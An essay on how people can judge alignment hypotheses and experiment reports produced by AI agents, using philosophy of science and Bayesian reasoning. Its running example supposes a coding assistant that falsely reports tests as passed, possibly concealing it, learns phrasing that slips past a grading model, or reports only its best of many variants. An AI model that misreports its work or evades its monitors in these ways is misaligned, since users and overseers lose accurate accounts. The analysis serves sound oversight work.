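# Validating alignment hypotheses generated by AI systems

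## Discovering an idea and justifying it

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Much alignment research produces alignment hypotheses, which are claims, true or false, about how to align a model, why it behaves as it does, or whether it is safe to use. Until recently, people came up with nearly all of these hypotheses. AI systems now propose them too, and an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent built to do alignment research, also runs experiments on its proposals and reports the results. Someone then has to decide whether to accept what it reports.

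The proposals can be quite varied. For example, suppose a company sells an AI coding assistant that occasionally tells users its code passed tests it never ran. The company asks a second AI system to work on the problem.

The second system might propose training the assistant with a reward for admitting that it ran no tests whenever the log of its actions contains no test run. The hypothesis is that this reward makes false reports rarer on both familiar and unfamiliar jobs. To check this, the company can train one copy of the assistant with the new reward and one without, then compare how often they make false reports on programming jobs that weren't used to devise the method.

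It might instead offer an explanation, such as that the assistant has picked up a habit of ending every job with a message of success, whatever happened before. A rival explanation is that the assistant keeps track of having skipped the tests and conceals it. The training experiment would not distinguish between these two explanations. A better check is to interrupt the assistant halfway through a job, when no closing message is due, and ask whether it has run the tests. If the problem is only a habit in how it writes closing messages, its answers should be accurate.

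A third possible contribution is a proof. Suppose a reviewer inspects each report with probability 1/100, independently of the others. The chance that 300 false reports all escape inspection is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the reviewer has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. This arithmetic can be checked by going through the steps, without an experiment, but that does not show that the assumptions hold. The assistant must be unable to tell which reports the reviewer will inspect, and the reviewer must recognise a false report on seeing one.

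The system might also write a safety argument that the assistant is safe enough for a bank's back office because the new training has made false reports rare and the inspections will catch the rest. The checker then has to look for what is missing from the argument. In this case, an assistant that makes only one false report has a 99% chance of escaping inspection, and in a bank a single false report may be enough to cause serious harm.

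### The two contexts

In the 1930s, philosophers of science argued that the source of an idea does not matter, though they had human scientists in mind. The stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the idea of benzene as a ring came to him from a dream about a snake with its tail in its mouth. Mizrahi retells the story in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, a 2025 paper on the use of AI in research, to make the usual point that support for the ring structure comes from experiment and observation, not from the dream. It would have made no difference if the idea had come to Kekulé in the shower.

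The terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" come from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The first is the process by which someone or something comes up with a hypothesis. The second consists of the tests and arguments that show how far the evidence supports it. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) wanted to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology. He observed that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and skips whole groups of steps, and he left the study of it to psychologists. He thought philosophers should work on a "rational reconstruction", an orderly version of the thought with its logical links written out. His closest everyday comparison was the difference between "the thinker's way of finding this theorem" and the way the thinker presents it to a public.

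*On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) shows that, for Reichenbach, putting an argument in order does not yet justify it. A reconstruction has to stay faithful to the original thought, so it can contain steps that nothing justifies. Writing the argument out makes it possible to judge, but it still has to be judged. Likewise, a fluent research report from an AI agent can contain unjustified steps and needs to be assessed separately.

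Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959), had already drawn much the same line. How a new idea occurs to a person may interest psychologists, Popper held, but it is irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge. That analysis starts once somebody has put the idea forward, and it can proceed along four lines. Applied to the habit explanation of the false reports, they come out roughly as follows:

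- Do the consequences of the explanation contradict one another?
- Does it rule anything out, or would it fit whatever the assistant did?
- Would it be an advance on the explanations already on offer, if it survived?
- Do its predictions hold, above all those that the current explanation does not yield or that contradict it?

Interrupting the assistant halfway through a job is a test of the last sort.

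Popper and Reichenbach disagreed about what passing a test shows about a theory. Popper thought it never shows that the theory is true or even probable. He called such a theory "corroborated", meaning only that it has survived testing so far. Reichenbach thought that science deals in degrees of probability. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate how likely the safety claim is to be true, so Reichenbach's view suits the practical problem better, though Popper's advice on which predictions to test still applies.

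Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society* emphasizes that justification, on Reichenbach's account, is also public, meaning that other people can repeat it. Reichenbach often wrote of "controlling" a claim, in the sense of the German *kontrollieren* (to check). In his example, an engineer sees the current in a vacuum tube jump when a certain gas enters it. The engineer does not believe it at first, checks the wires and batteries, and then swaps in a tube whose behaviour is already known. Anyone with the same equipment could repeat these checks.

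Reichenbach and Popper both doubted that a method could produce ideas. In *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*, Schiemann quotes Reichenbach's 1951 remark that no logical rules exist for building a "discovery machine" to take over the work of the genius. Computer scientists later wrote programs that recovered known laws, including BACON, which could arrive at Kepler's third law of planetary motion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* entry notes that such programs could not determine for themselves which data were relevant or what form of law to look for. Today's AI agents make such choices all the time, so Reichenbach's remark is out of date. The distinction between discovery and justification still holds, because Popper offered his doubts about a method of discovery as a side opinion, and his arguments did not depend on them.

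Schiemann points out that one can ask what supports an idea at every stage of its development. The distinction between discovery and justification therefore doesn't require discovery to finish before justification begins, and it can still be applied to an agent that proposes, tests and revises ideas in a loop.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is treating a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true. A textbook example, which Mizrahi borrows, is dismissing the theory of relativity because Einstein was Jewish.

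The example may be closely tied to the origin of the distinction. The philosopher Ronald Giere suggested in 1999 that Reichenbach wanted a theory of knowledge on which nobody could separate "Jewish" from "Aryan" science, and that the matter was as personal for him as it was philosophical. Reichenbach's biography fits Giere's suggestion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the National Socialists considered him Jewish, and he lost his university post and his radio work and moved to Istanbul in 1933. He wrote *Experience and Prediction* in exile.

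Howard offers a rival reading in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*. He argues that Reichenbach was arguing against Otto Neurath, a Viennese economist and philosopher who held that social and political values play a part when scientists choose between theories, and should do so openly. A documented quarrel between the two men supports this reading, although Reichenbach does not name Neurath as the target in his pages on the distinction. Giere offered his own view only as a suggestion. Reichenbach could easily have had both motives, since on either reading he was trying to keep facts about the people who hold a theory out of judgments about whether it is true.

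A mathematician who rejects a proof because a language model wrote it commits the fallacy, and so does a manager who adopts a training method because the strongest available model recommended it. Mizrahi worries mostly about people accepting claims because an AI made them. He writes that "the computer said so" should justify nothing in science, and he cites the Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, or "take nobody's word for it."

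The word "settled" in the definition matters because, as Mizrahi grants, the origin of an idea may have some bearing on its truth. He argues that scientists should then assess the origin openly, as part of the justification, and ask whether that kind of source is reliable. Dreams are not reliable, but it is less obvious whether an AI system's track record could show that it is, and critics of the distinction have long made the same point about human sources.

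### Using systems that nobody can explain

Most AI systems that scientists use are opaque. Engineers can read every number inside a neural network and still be unable to explain, in terms a person can follow, how it gets from an input to an output. If justification has to be open to inspection, this opacity looks like a serious obstacle to learning anything from such a system.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that often it is no obstacle at all, and gives two cases. The first comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between certain geometric measurements of a knot and an algebraic quantity, its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78 percent of the time, where chance would have given 25 percent, so there was probably something to find. They then measured which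 inputs affected the predictions most, and three stood out. From these three the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the "natural slope", and framed a conjecture. They constructed knots that violated it, repaired it, and proved the result: there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume and inj is the injectivity radius, another geometric measure. Someone can check the proof without knowing anything about the network, and the theorem would still be true if the network's 78 percent result had been a fluke.

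Duede's other case is about predicting where aftershocks will follow a large earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a trained network scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's forecasts with the spatial patterns of known physical quantities. Three quantities they had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts, and they reworked the theory around these quantities. Duede holds that the new theory is justified on its own merits because it agrees with first principles, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory did.

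In the earthquake case, justification is less clearly separate from discovery than in the knot case. Duede requires scientists to justify the hypothesis "by means distinct from those used to produce it". A proof meets this condition completely, but a comparison with data meets it only if the network did not learn from those data. Better prediction is part of the support for the new theory, so if the geophysicists tested the theory on the same earthquakes that the network had learned from, that support would not be wholly separate from the discovery.

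Duede also cautions that when people treat the network's output as the finding itself, or base a medical diagnosis on it, nobody can evaluate the reasons for the finding, because they lie inside the network. Good accuracy on unseen cases raises confidence, but he thinks it falls short of what most disciplines require.

Mizrahi turns this into a rule that scientists should use opaque AI in the context of discovery but not in the context of justification, at least until its workings can be explained. One of his two arguments is based on the genetic fallacy. The other is that science requires researchers to disclose how they analyse their data, which they cannot do if they rely on an opaque system. He overstates this second argument when he writes that nobody can test such a system's outputs at all without knowing how it works. The knot theorem is a counterexample, and Mizrahi himself recommends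 that ideas from opaque systems undergo the established tests. The narrower claim that an opaque process cannot by itself be the reason for believing its output is still sound.

### When the AI also runs the test

Mizrahi's main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins. Scientists decide what to do with its predictions. An automated alignment researcher does far more. Given the fault in the coding assistant, it could propose the new reward, write the training code, choose the programming jobs for the comparison, run everything, have another model grade the reports, interpret the numbers and write them up. In experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI agents have searched for an alignment method in roughly this way. Read literally, Mizrahi's rule would allow the AI to propose the reward but forbid it from doing the other steps.

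That rule is too strict for some of the steps. Anyone competent can read training code and run it again, whoever or whatever wrote it. Human experimenters' brains are opaque too, but colleagues can still check their results by examining the methods and repeating the measurement, as Reichenbach's engineer did with the tube. So the rule makes more sense applied to what each step produces, and whether other people can check it, than to who or what carried out the step.

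Grading is harder because a grading model's verdicts are opaque outputs that serve as evidence. Suppose the grader flags 100 of 1,000 reports from the ordinary assistant as false, and 60 of 1,000 from the retrained one. The training may have worked, or it may have taught the assistant vaguer phrasing, so that the grader now misses 40 false reports of a kind it used to catch. A person can investigate this without examining the grader's internals by reading a random sample of 100 of the 940 reports it passed. If the grader missed 40, about four of the 100 should be false, and the chance of finding none is about 1 percent. A company that knows roughly how often its grader errs, and on which kind of report, has a decent reason to keep using it, although Mizrahi's rule would exclude it altogether.

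Other steps depend on how the agent found the result. If the agent tried forty versions of the reward and reported the best, rerunning its code may reproduce the same figures without revealing the other thirty-nine. The reported improvement is then weaker evidence than it looks, and the checker can know this only by knowing how the agent arrived at it. Interpreting the result raises a different problem. The drop in false reports does not establish that the assistant has become more honest, which is a new hypothesis that needs its own tests.

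Duede's condition handles all this better than a ban does because it focuses on whether the test is distinct from the process that produced the idea. But distinctness comes in degrees. A second copy of the same model is hardly a separate judge of the first one's work. A model from another company may be more independent, and so may a person who doesn't rely on the agent's own summary. Outsiders can ignore the method's AI origin if they rerun the comparison on new jobs and grade the reports themselves, but not if they have only the agent's write-up. Most actual cases fall between these two, and for them the 1930s answer needs a condition specifying when a checker may ignore where a hypothesis came from.

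## When the source of a hypothesis counts as evidence

Probability theory supplies such a condition. Let H be a hypothesis, E the evidence a checker has for it, and S the fact that it came from a particular source. The checker can ignore the source when

P(H | E, S) = P(H | E)

The evidence screens off the source when the probability of H given both the evidence and the source is the same as its probability given the evidence alone. Knowing the source may have been useful before the evidence came in, but afterwards it does not change the probability of H.

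In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, the sidewalk is slippery with probability 90 percent. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of a slippery sidewalk at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 percent, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

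Yudkowsky argues that expert opinion works similarly. In his example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a listener gives the geologist's claim a 90 percent probability and the teenager's 10 percent. If both then present equally good, full technical cases and the references check out, the geologist's advantage almost disappears. Yudkowsky reasons that the truth of a claim affects how good the arguments for it are, and the arguments affect what experts believe, so a listener who has examined the arguments learns little more from the expert's belief.

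One reader commented that the same words, rearranged, would show that authority screens off argument. But the chain runs from the arguments to the expert's belief, and experts make some errors in forming that belief. A listener who knows only what the expert believes can therefore still learn from the arguments.

Other comments raise stronger objections. Experts' arguments are often only a small part of what convinced them, so a listener who has heard the arguments hasn't heard all the reasons for the belief. Listeners also overrate their ability to follow technical arguments. One commenter thought that a layperson who tried to work through all the evidence on global warming would do worse than one who decided which experts to trust. Yudkowsky accepts some of this. He assumes that the listener can follow the argument, and he grants that good authorities are more likely to know about any counterevidence,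 so their word still carries a little weight after they have made their case.

Another commenter offered a counterexample in which the argument is a valid proof. Suppose an agent always takes the action that a proof shows to be best, and someone shows it a proof that the left box yields $5 and the right box nothing. The agent takes the left box. Because it never opens the right one, the statement "if the agent opens the right box, it gets nothing" is vacuously true, even if the box contains $10. Whoever chooses which proofs the agent sees can therefore steer it with valid proofs alone. The counterexample depends on the proof being about the reader's own choice, and the commenter wasn't sure that it carries over to everyday reasoning. Even when an argument is about something else, a source can mislead by passing on only the sound arguments that favour one side.

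### How the source enters Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows where a source can make a difference. Written in terms of odds, it is

P(H | E, S) / P(¬H | E, S) = [P(H | S) / P(¬H | S)] × [P(E | H, S) / P(E | ¬H, S)]

where ¬H means that H is false. The left side gives the odds on H after the evidence. The first bracket gives the odds before it, known as the prior odds. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. S appears in both brackets. Unless two changes happen to cancel, the source drops out only if it affects neither.

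The source of a hypothesis can affect its prior probability, and therefore how probable it is after passing a test. Suppose a company's test passes 80 percent of the training methods that work and 5 percent of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 16. If a method comes from a source whose ideas work one time in five, a pass raises the probability that it works from 20 to 80 percent. If the source's ideas work one time in fifty, the same pass raises it from 2 percent to only about 25.

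The source can also change how likely the evidence was to look good. Suppose the agent that tried forty versions of the new reward announces only that one of them passed. If no reward of this kind works, and each version has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. The announcement was therefore likely even if no such reward works, so the likelihood ratio in favor of one working can't be more than about 1.15. Statisticians can correct for this if they know the number of attempts.

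More testing helps when the prior is low. In the example with a likelihood ratio of 16, a second independent pass takes the two methods to about 98 and 84 percent, and a third takes both above 98. Wesley Salmon discusses this "washing out of the priors" in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* and points out that it depends on people agreeing about the likelihoods. This matters here because, if the retrained assistant has learned to phrase false reports so that the grading model misses them, a hundred more tests with the same grader will all look good because the grader keeps missing them.

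A checker can often screen off the source of a hypothesis by collecting more evidence. If E is only the announcement that a version passed, the number of attempts matters. If E includes the scores of all forty versions, the checker can work out how much evidence the best score provides, regardless of who or what ran them. Whether a source is screened off therefore depends on what the checker knows. An AI's authorship is relevant only when the checker can learn something from it about the prior or the likelihoods that the rest of the evidence leaves out.

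### What the critics of the distinction attack

Since the 1960s many philosophers have attacked the distinction between discovery and justification, but they have attacked different versions of it. Paul Hoyningen-Huene found seven in the literature, which Aufrecht (2010) sets out in *Values in Science*. In some, discovery comes first and justification later. In others, historians and psychologists study discovery while philosophers study justification. Others separate empirical matters from logical ones. Hoyningen-Huene thinks everyone should accept one core version, the difference between describing what happened and judging whether a claim is acceptable.

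An agent that revises its ideas as it tests them is a counterexample only to the claim that generating and testing hypotheses happen at separate times. How the agent arrived at this reward and whether the company should adopt it are still different questions, even when answering one helps to answer the other. Screening off is a stronger claim than this basic distinction, because it requires that in a given case, knowing how the agent arrived at the reward adds nothing to the decision about whether to adopt it. This can be true for a proof that fits on one page even if it is false for the forty rewards.

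Aufrecht objects that Reichenbach was comparing two descriptions of thinking, one as it actually happened and one as reconstructed. She would rather keep the various versions of the distinction as tools and judge each by its usefulness. Her reading of Reichenbach seems right, but Hoyningen-Huene's core distinction does not depend on Reichenbach having held it, and it is the useful version for someone deciding whether to accept a result.

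In *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990), Salmon defends the distinction between discovery and justification, which Thomas Kuhn had rejected in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn argued that scientists cannot choose between theories without judging how plausible they are, for instance how simple they are and how well they fit neighbouring theories. He seems to have rejected the distinction because such judgements looked like part of discovery. Salmon came to agree that scientists need these judgements, but he counted them as part of justification because Bayes' rule includes them as the prior.

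Salmon includes the circumstances in which a hypothesis originates among the grounds for its prior, and calls these grounds "pragmatic". Serious scientists sometimes propose hypotheses that succeed, but cranks almost never do. Salmon also thinks people may fairly wonder about a competent scientist's ideas outside that scientist's field.

This could allow the genetic fallacy again, as Salmon recognizes. If a prior is just a personal degree of belief, it could reflect a hangover, a lovers' quarrel or a prejudice against the originator's ethnic group. He therefore asks that priors be estimates of how often hypotheses of that type have succeeded. By this standard, the fact that a language model proposed a hypothesis counts for or against it only if someone has a record of how such proposals turn out.

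It is hard to know which success rate to use, because every hypothesis belongs to many types. The new reward is a proposal from a particular model, a proposal from a language model, a proposal about rewards, and a small change to a method that already works, and these types may have very different success rates. Salmon admits that the estimates are rough and relies on further evidence to make their errors matter less. This works well for a training method that a company can test repeatedly, but poorly for a claim that a model will behave well in some rare emergency, where there may be few tests or none and the conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

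### Support from a derivation, and the decision to pursue

Popper held that a hypothesis should be judged by whether it survives tests. Thomas Nickles and Larry Laudan drew attention to an older view, in which a claim gains support from being derived in the right way from what people already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories of this kind "generative" and distinguishes them from "consequentialist" theories, in which a claim gains support when its consequences agree with observation.

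Aufrecht summarises Laudan's account of how the older view lost support. Bacon, Descartes, Leibniz and Newton wanted rules for deriving certain knowledge from observations. Testing could not offer certainty, because a theory nobody had thought of might have the same consequences. When scientists gave up on certainty, this stopped being an objection to testing. Laudan adds that rules for deriving hypotheses from observations are plausible for a simple law, such as that gases expand when heated, but much less so for a complicated theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later historians have found the contrast less sharp, since early modern authors did not expect absolute certainty from their methods.

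The way a hypothesis was derived still supports it in some cases. For example, the whole case for the claim that 300 false reports have about a 5 percent chance of all escaping inspection is the calculation that produced the number. Ignoring the history of a hypothesis can therefore discard the reasons for it.

The best reply is that a derivation which supports a claim is itself an argument, and once it is written down, others can check it regardless of who wrote it. So Nickles's point counts against the idea that only tested consequences matter, but it does not affect the condition for screening off. An AI agent's reasoning can therefore support its result only if the steps are written down and a checker can follow them.

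Laudan also argued, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), that deciding to pursue a theory is different from deciding to accept it. A scientist can have good reason to spend a year on an idea that nobody should yet believe. The source of an idea matters most at this stage, because there is no test result yet to make it irrelevant. A laboratory with 500 proposals and the computing power to test 20 has to choose partly by where they came from. Choosing to test an idea lends it no support, but nobody accepts an untested idea, so a bias in choosing what to test limits which ideas can later be accepted.

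### A bias that every rival shares

Kathleen Okruhlik developed this worry in *Gender and the Biological Sciences* (1994). Scientists test theories largely by comparing them with their rivals, so they can at most pick the best of the theories proposed. If everyone who proposes theories shares a bias, such as an assumption about the natural roles of men and women, all the rivals may contain it, in which case even a fair comparison will pick a theory that contains it.

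Salmon's mathematics shows how this can happen. For the full version of Bayes' rule, the list of theories has to cover every possibility, so it must include a "catchall", the hypothesis that none of the theories so far proposed is right. Salmon thinks nobody can say how probable the evidence is on the catchall, since that would mean predicting the future of science. His solution is to compare two theories directly:

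P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

The catchall cancels out. What remains can show that T₁ is better than T₂, but not that T₁ is probably true.

Salmon illustrates the danger with an example from astronomy. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which the Copernican system predicts and the Ptolemaic system rules out. This would settle the matter for Copernicus if these were the only two candidates, but Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles a stationary earth and the other planets circle the sun, predicts the same phases. Tycho's system also explains why astronomers saw no yearly shift in the positions of the stars, which the Copernicans could explain only by placing the stars enormously far away. Salmon judges that Tycho's was the best theory available until Newton.

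The same thing could happen with the coding assistant. One explanation of its false reports was a habit of ending every job with a message of success, and the other was concealment. The experiment was to interrupt the assistant halfway through a job and ask whether it had run the tests. Suppose that neither explanation is right, and the software that runs the tests returns "passed" whenever it times out. If interrupted after a timeout, the assistant relies on that message and wrongly answers that it has run the tests, so the comparison favors concealment. If this result makes concealment nine times as probable as habit, the probability of concealment is 90 percent only if one of the two explanations must be true. If there is a 50 percent chance that neither is true, the probability of concealment falls to 45 percent.

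Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) similarly argues from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. Getting proposals from people with different assumptions is an obvious remedy for Okruhlik's problem, but Stanford's has no obvious remedy, because the missing theory may be one that nobody at the time could think of. The philosopher Abner Shimony, whom Salmon cites, recommends giving the catchall a fairly high prior and each proposed theory a fairly low one.

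Defenders of the distinction can reasonably reply to Okruhlik that experiments compare theories with the world as well as with each other, so every theory that shares a false assumption may fail. People can also test the assumption itself, but only once someone has thought to state it. Salmon describes how twenty years passed between Volta's battery and Oersted's discovery that a current deflects a compass needle. The effect shows up only when the needle is in the right position, because the force acts around the wire and not towards it. Other scientists already had the equipment to do the experiment, but Salmon thinks their metaphysical commitments kept them from trying.

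### Prediction and accommodation

There is a large literature on whether a hypothesis's author used the data to build it. A hypothesis accommodates the data its author used, and it predicts any other data it fits, even if those data are older than the hypothesis. Predictivism is the view that data support a hypothesis more strongly when it predicted them than when it accommodated them.

Eric Barnes's *The Paradox of Predictivism* begins with two financial advisers whose theories both fit the last five years of prices. One published before those five years and the other after. Most people would hire the first, but that preference makes a theory's credibility depend on its author's life story. Barnes calls this view "biographicalism". Many philosophers find it absurd, because the theories and the prices are the same whatever the advisers knew and intended.

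The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), which Barnes also wrote, describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person sees 99 coin flips, recites them and adds that the next will be heads. Another predicts 100 flips in advance, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same hypothesis about all 100 flips, but nearly everyone trusts the second person more about the last one. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so even someone who had put the odds against the predictor having a reliable method at a trillion trillion to one should now think a reliable method far more likely than luck.

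Roger White generalised the idea by comparing a theorist's reliability to an archer's aim. If the theorist designed a theory to fit the data, that explains the fit, so the fit is not evidence that the theorist is reliable. If not, a likely explanation is that the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to pick true ones, which is a reason to trust the rest of the theory. In Bayesian terms, the success is evidence that the source is reliable, which raises the probability of its other proposals.

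Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober locate the problem in overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it captures their random errors as well. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), they suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this. One guard is a score due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

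log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. Suppose a model with three such quantities gives the data a log probability of −120, and one with twelve gives −115. Their scores are −123 and −127, so the simpler model should predict better although it fits the existing data less well. If everyone can see both models and compute their scores, Hitchcock and Sober think it no longer matters who predicted the data and who accommodated them, which is a clear case of screening off. If the models or the methods behind them are hidden, a successful prediction is evidence that the author did not overfit.

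Barnes's explanation instead depends on the evidence on which someone endorses a theory, regardless of how the theory was produced. A person who endorses a theory before seeing the data must have other reasons for it. If the theory's prediction comes true, that supports those reasons, which in turn support the theory. He thinks this preserves the distinction between discovery and justification, because endorsing a theory is a public act that is part of assessing it.

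In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has earlier knowledge behind it, and that this knowledge is what makes it more credible. Colin Howson agreed, and gave a simple case in which accommodation provides good evidence. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and infers that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in the draws. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Deborah Mayo makes the same point with the average of a class's test scores.

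John Worrall's *Prediction and accommodation revisited* also denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall holds that data used to set an adjustable quantity in a theory support the resulting theory only if its core has independent support. This idea is especially useful for training methods. Suppose the agent uses 500 programming jobs to decide how large the new reward should be. Those jobs can show which size is best, assuming that the reward works. They give little evidence that it does work, so the company needs other jobs to test that.

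Finnur Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025) argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own. A scientist who has made a prediction has a motive to fake or trim the data to fit it, whereas one who builds the hypothesis after seeing the data can change the hypothesis instead. The paper cites a review of surveys in which 2 percent of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14 percent knew of colleagues who had. Suppose a hypothesis has probability 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they aren't. A checker who is 95 percent sure of the data should give the hypothesis a probability of 0.775, and one who is 85 percent sure should give it 0.725. Accommodation loses this advantage over prediction when the checker collects the data personally.

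*State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, describes considerable disagreement about the value of prediction, but philosophers agree on more than this suggests. White calls it uncontroversial that prediction can be a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method, and Robin Collins, a critic of predictivism, concedes that it can reveal something about a theory's structure. They disagree about whether prediction would still matter to someone who knew everything else. White thinks it would, because even well-informed scientists can't be sure how reliable their methods are. He is probably right that they can't be sure, but that uncertainty is a reason to measure a method's reliability directly where possible.

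### Human and AI authors

Much of this applies to people and AI systems alike. A person who tries forty rewards and reports one produces the same evidence as an agent that does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a human case, a study reported in 1959 that compared so many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with so many later traits that some strong correlations were likely by chance. Salmon's demand for a record of success and Akaike's penalty for adjustable quantities also apply to any author.

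Overfitting and selection are more serious problems with AI authors because an agent can run far more variants than a person would have the patience for. If each of a hundred useless variants has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass more than 99 percent of the time. A persuasive argument may also be weaker evidence when a model wrote it. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of their answers, which can make a model better at producing arguments that look good whether or not they are, so its errors may be harder to spot.

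Okruhlik's argument gains the most force when AI systems generate the hypotheses. Human researchers share many assumptions, as the twenty years before Oersted's discovery suggest, but they have different teachers, interests and grudges. A hundred copies of one model share the same training. If one copy never proposes that the testing software might be at fault, the others may well not propose it either, so a hundred proposals can add little to the first.

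Prediction is harder to establish when a language model wrote the hypothesis. Philosophers already worried that a scientist who knew a result might tailor a theory to it without noticing. A model's training data may include the result or a discussion of it, and the model's reasoning may not reveal this. A correct "prediction" of a published finding is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict. Programming tasks that people wrote after the model's training ended are a better test.

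One old objection, however, is weaker for AI systems. Barnes quotes the complaint that working scientists usually can't find out how a theory's author arrived at it, because the facts come out only years later, when historians read the private papers. A company can log every experiment its agent runs. It can also test the same model on a thousand past problems it has not seen and count how often it is right, which nobody could have done with Kepler. That success rate measures the aim of White's archer and provides an actual frequency for Salmon's prior, but it describes one particular model, which the company may replace within months.

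## Deciding which AI proposals to test

A laboratory that can test only 20 of its 500 proposals has to decide which to test and how strong a result to require from each. Both decisions depend on how often proposals from a given source turn out to be right.

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis gave a formula for the share of positive results that are true. Let p be the share of a source's proposals that are true. The threshold, α, is the chance that a false proposal passes the test, and the power is the chance that a true one passes. Then

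share of passes that are true = (power × p) / [power × p + α × (1 − p)]

The table applies the formula to 1,000 proposals from each of the two sources compared earlier, whose ideas work one time in five and one time in fifty. The power is again 0.8.

| Share of proposals that are true | Threshold | True passes | False passes | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
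| 2% | 5% | 16 | 49 | about 25% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 16 | 4 | 80% |

The last row comes from solving the formula for the threshold. To make a share t of the passes true, the laboratory needs

α = power × p × (1 − t) / [t × (1 − p)]

which is about 0.4 percent when p is 0.02 and t is 0.8.

A stricter threshold takes more data. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, lowering the threshold from 5 to 0.4 percent while keeping the power at 0.8 takes about twice as many test jobs. With the original number of jobs, the stricter test would catch only about 44 percent of the methods that work, and 69 percent of the methods that passed would actually work.

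Ioannidis also allowed for bias, in which researchers report as passes a fraction u of the results that should have been failures. If u is 10 percent, only about 10 percent of the weaker source's passes are true at the 5 percent threshold, and tightening the threshold to 0.4 percent raises this only to about 14 percent. When an agent can make its failures look like successes, preventing that helps far more than a stricter threshold.

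### Turning a record into a prior

The formula needs a value for p, and a company's records usually show only how many proposals passed. Some of those passes were luck. The correction is

p = (pass rate − α) / (power − α)

With a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 5 percent, a source whose proposals pass 20 percent of the time has a p (the share of its proposals that work) of 0.20. A source with a pass rate of 6.5 percent has a p of only 0.02, and one with no good ideas would still have a pass rate of 5 percent. Reliably telling 6.5 from 5 percent would take roughly 1,400 tested proposals. Retesting the passes on new jobs takes fewer tests. If 13 of 200 proposals passed, probably about three work and ten passed by chance. A second test would pass most of the three and probably none of the ten.

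Short records can also mislead. A source whose ideas work one time in ten has about a 12 percent chance of producing 20 failures in a row, so 20 failures do not justify setting p to zero. If the company tested only the proposals that looked best, the record overstates how good the rest are.

### AI ideas before and after testing

The best-known comparison of human and AI research ideas used models that are now old. In its first study, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked experts to score ideas without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel, giving them 5.64 on a ten-point scale against 4.84 for the human ideas.

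In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned some of the ideas to 43 researchers, who carried out one each. Human experts had written 19 of these ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the resulting papers and code, again without knowing each idea's source.

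The AI ideas' average overall score fell by 1.98, from 5.38 to 3.41, while the human ideas' score fell by 0.63, from 4.60 to 3.97. The difference between the drops is statistically significant. The human ideas ended up ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects this lead could be chance. The lead is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but that analysis is less trustworthy because the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent.

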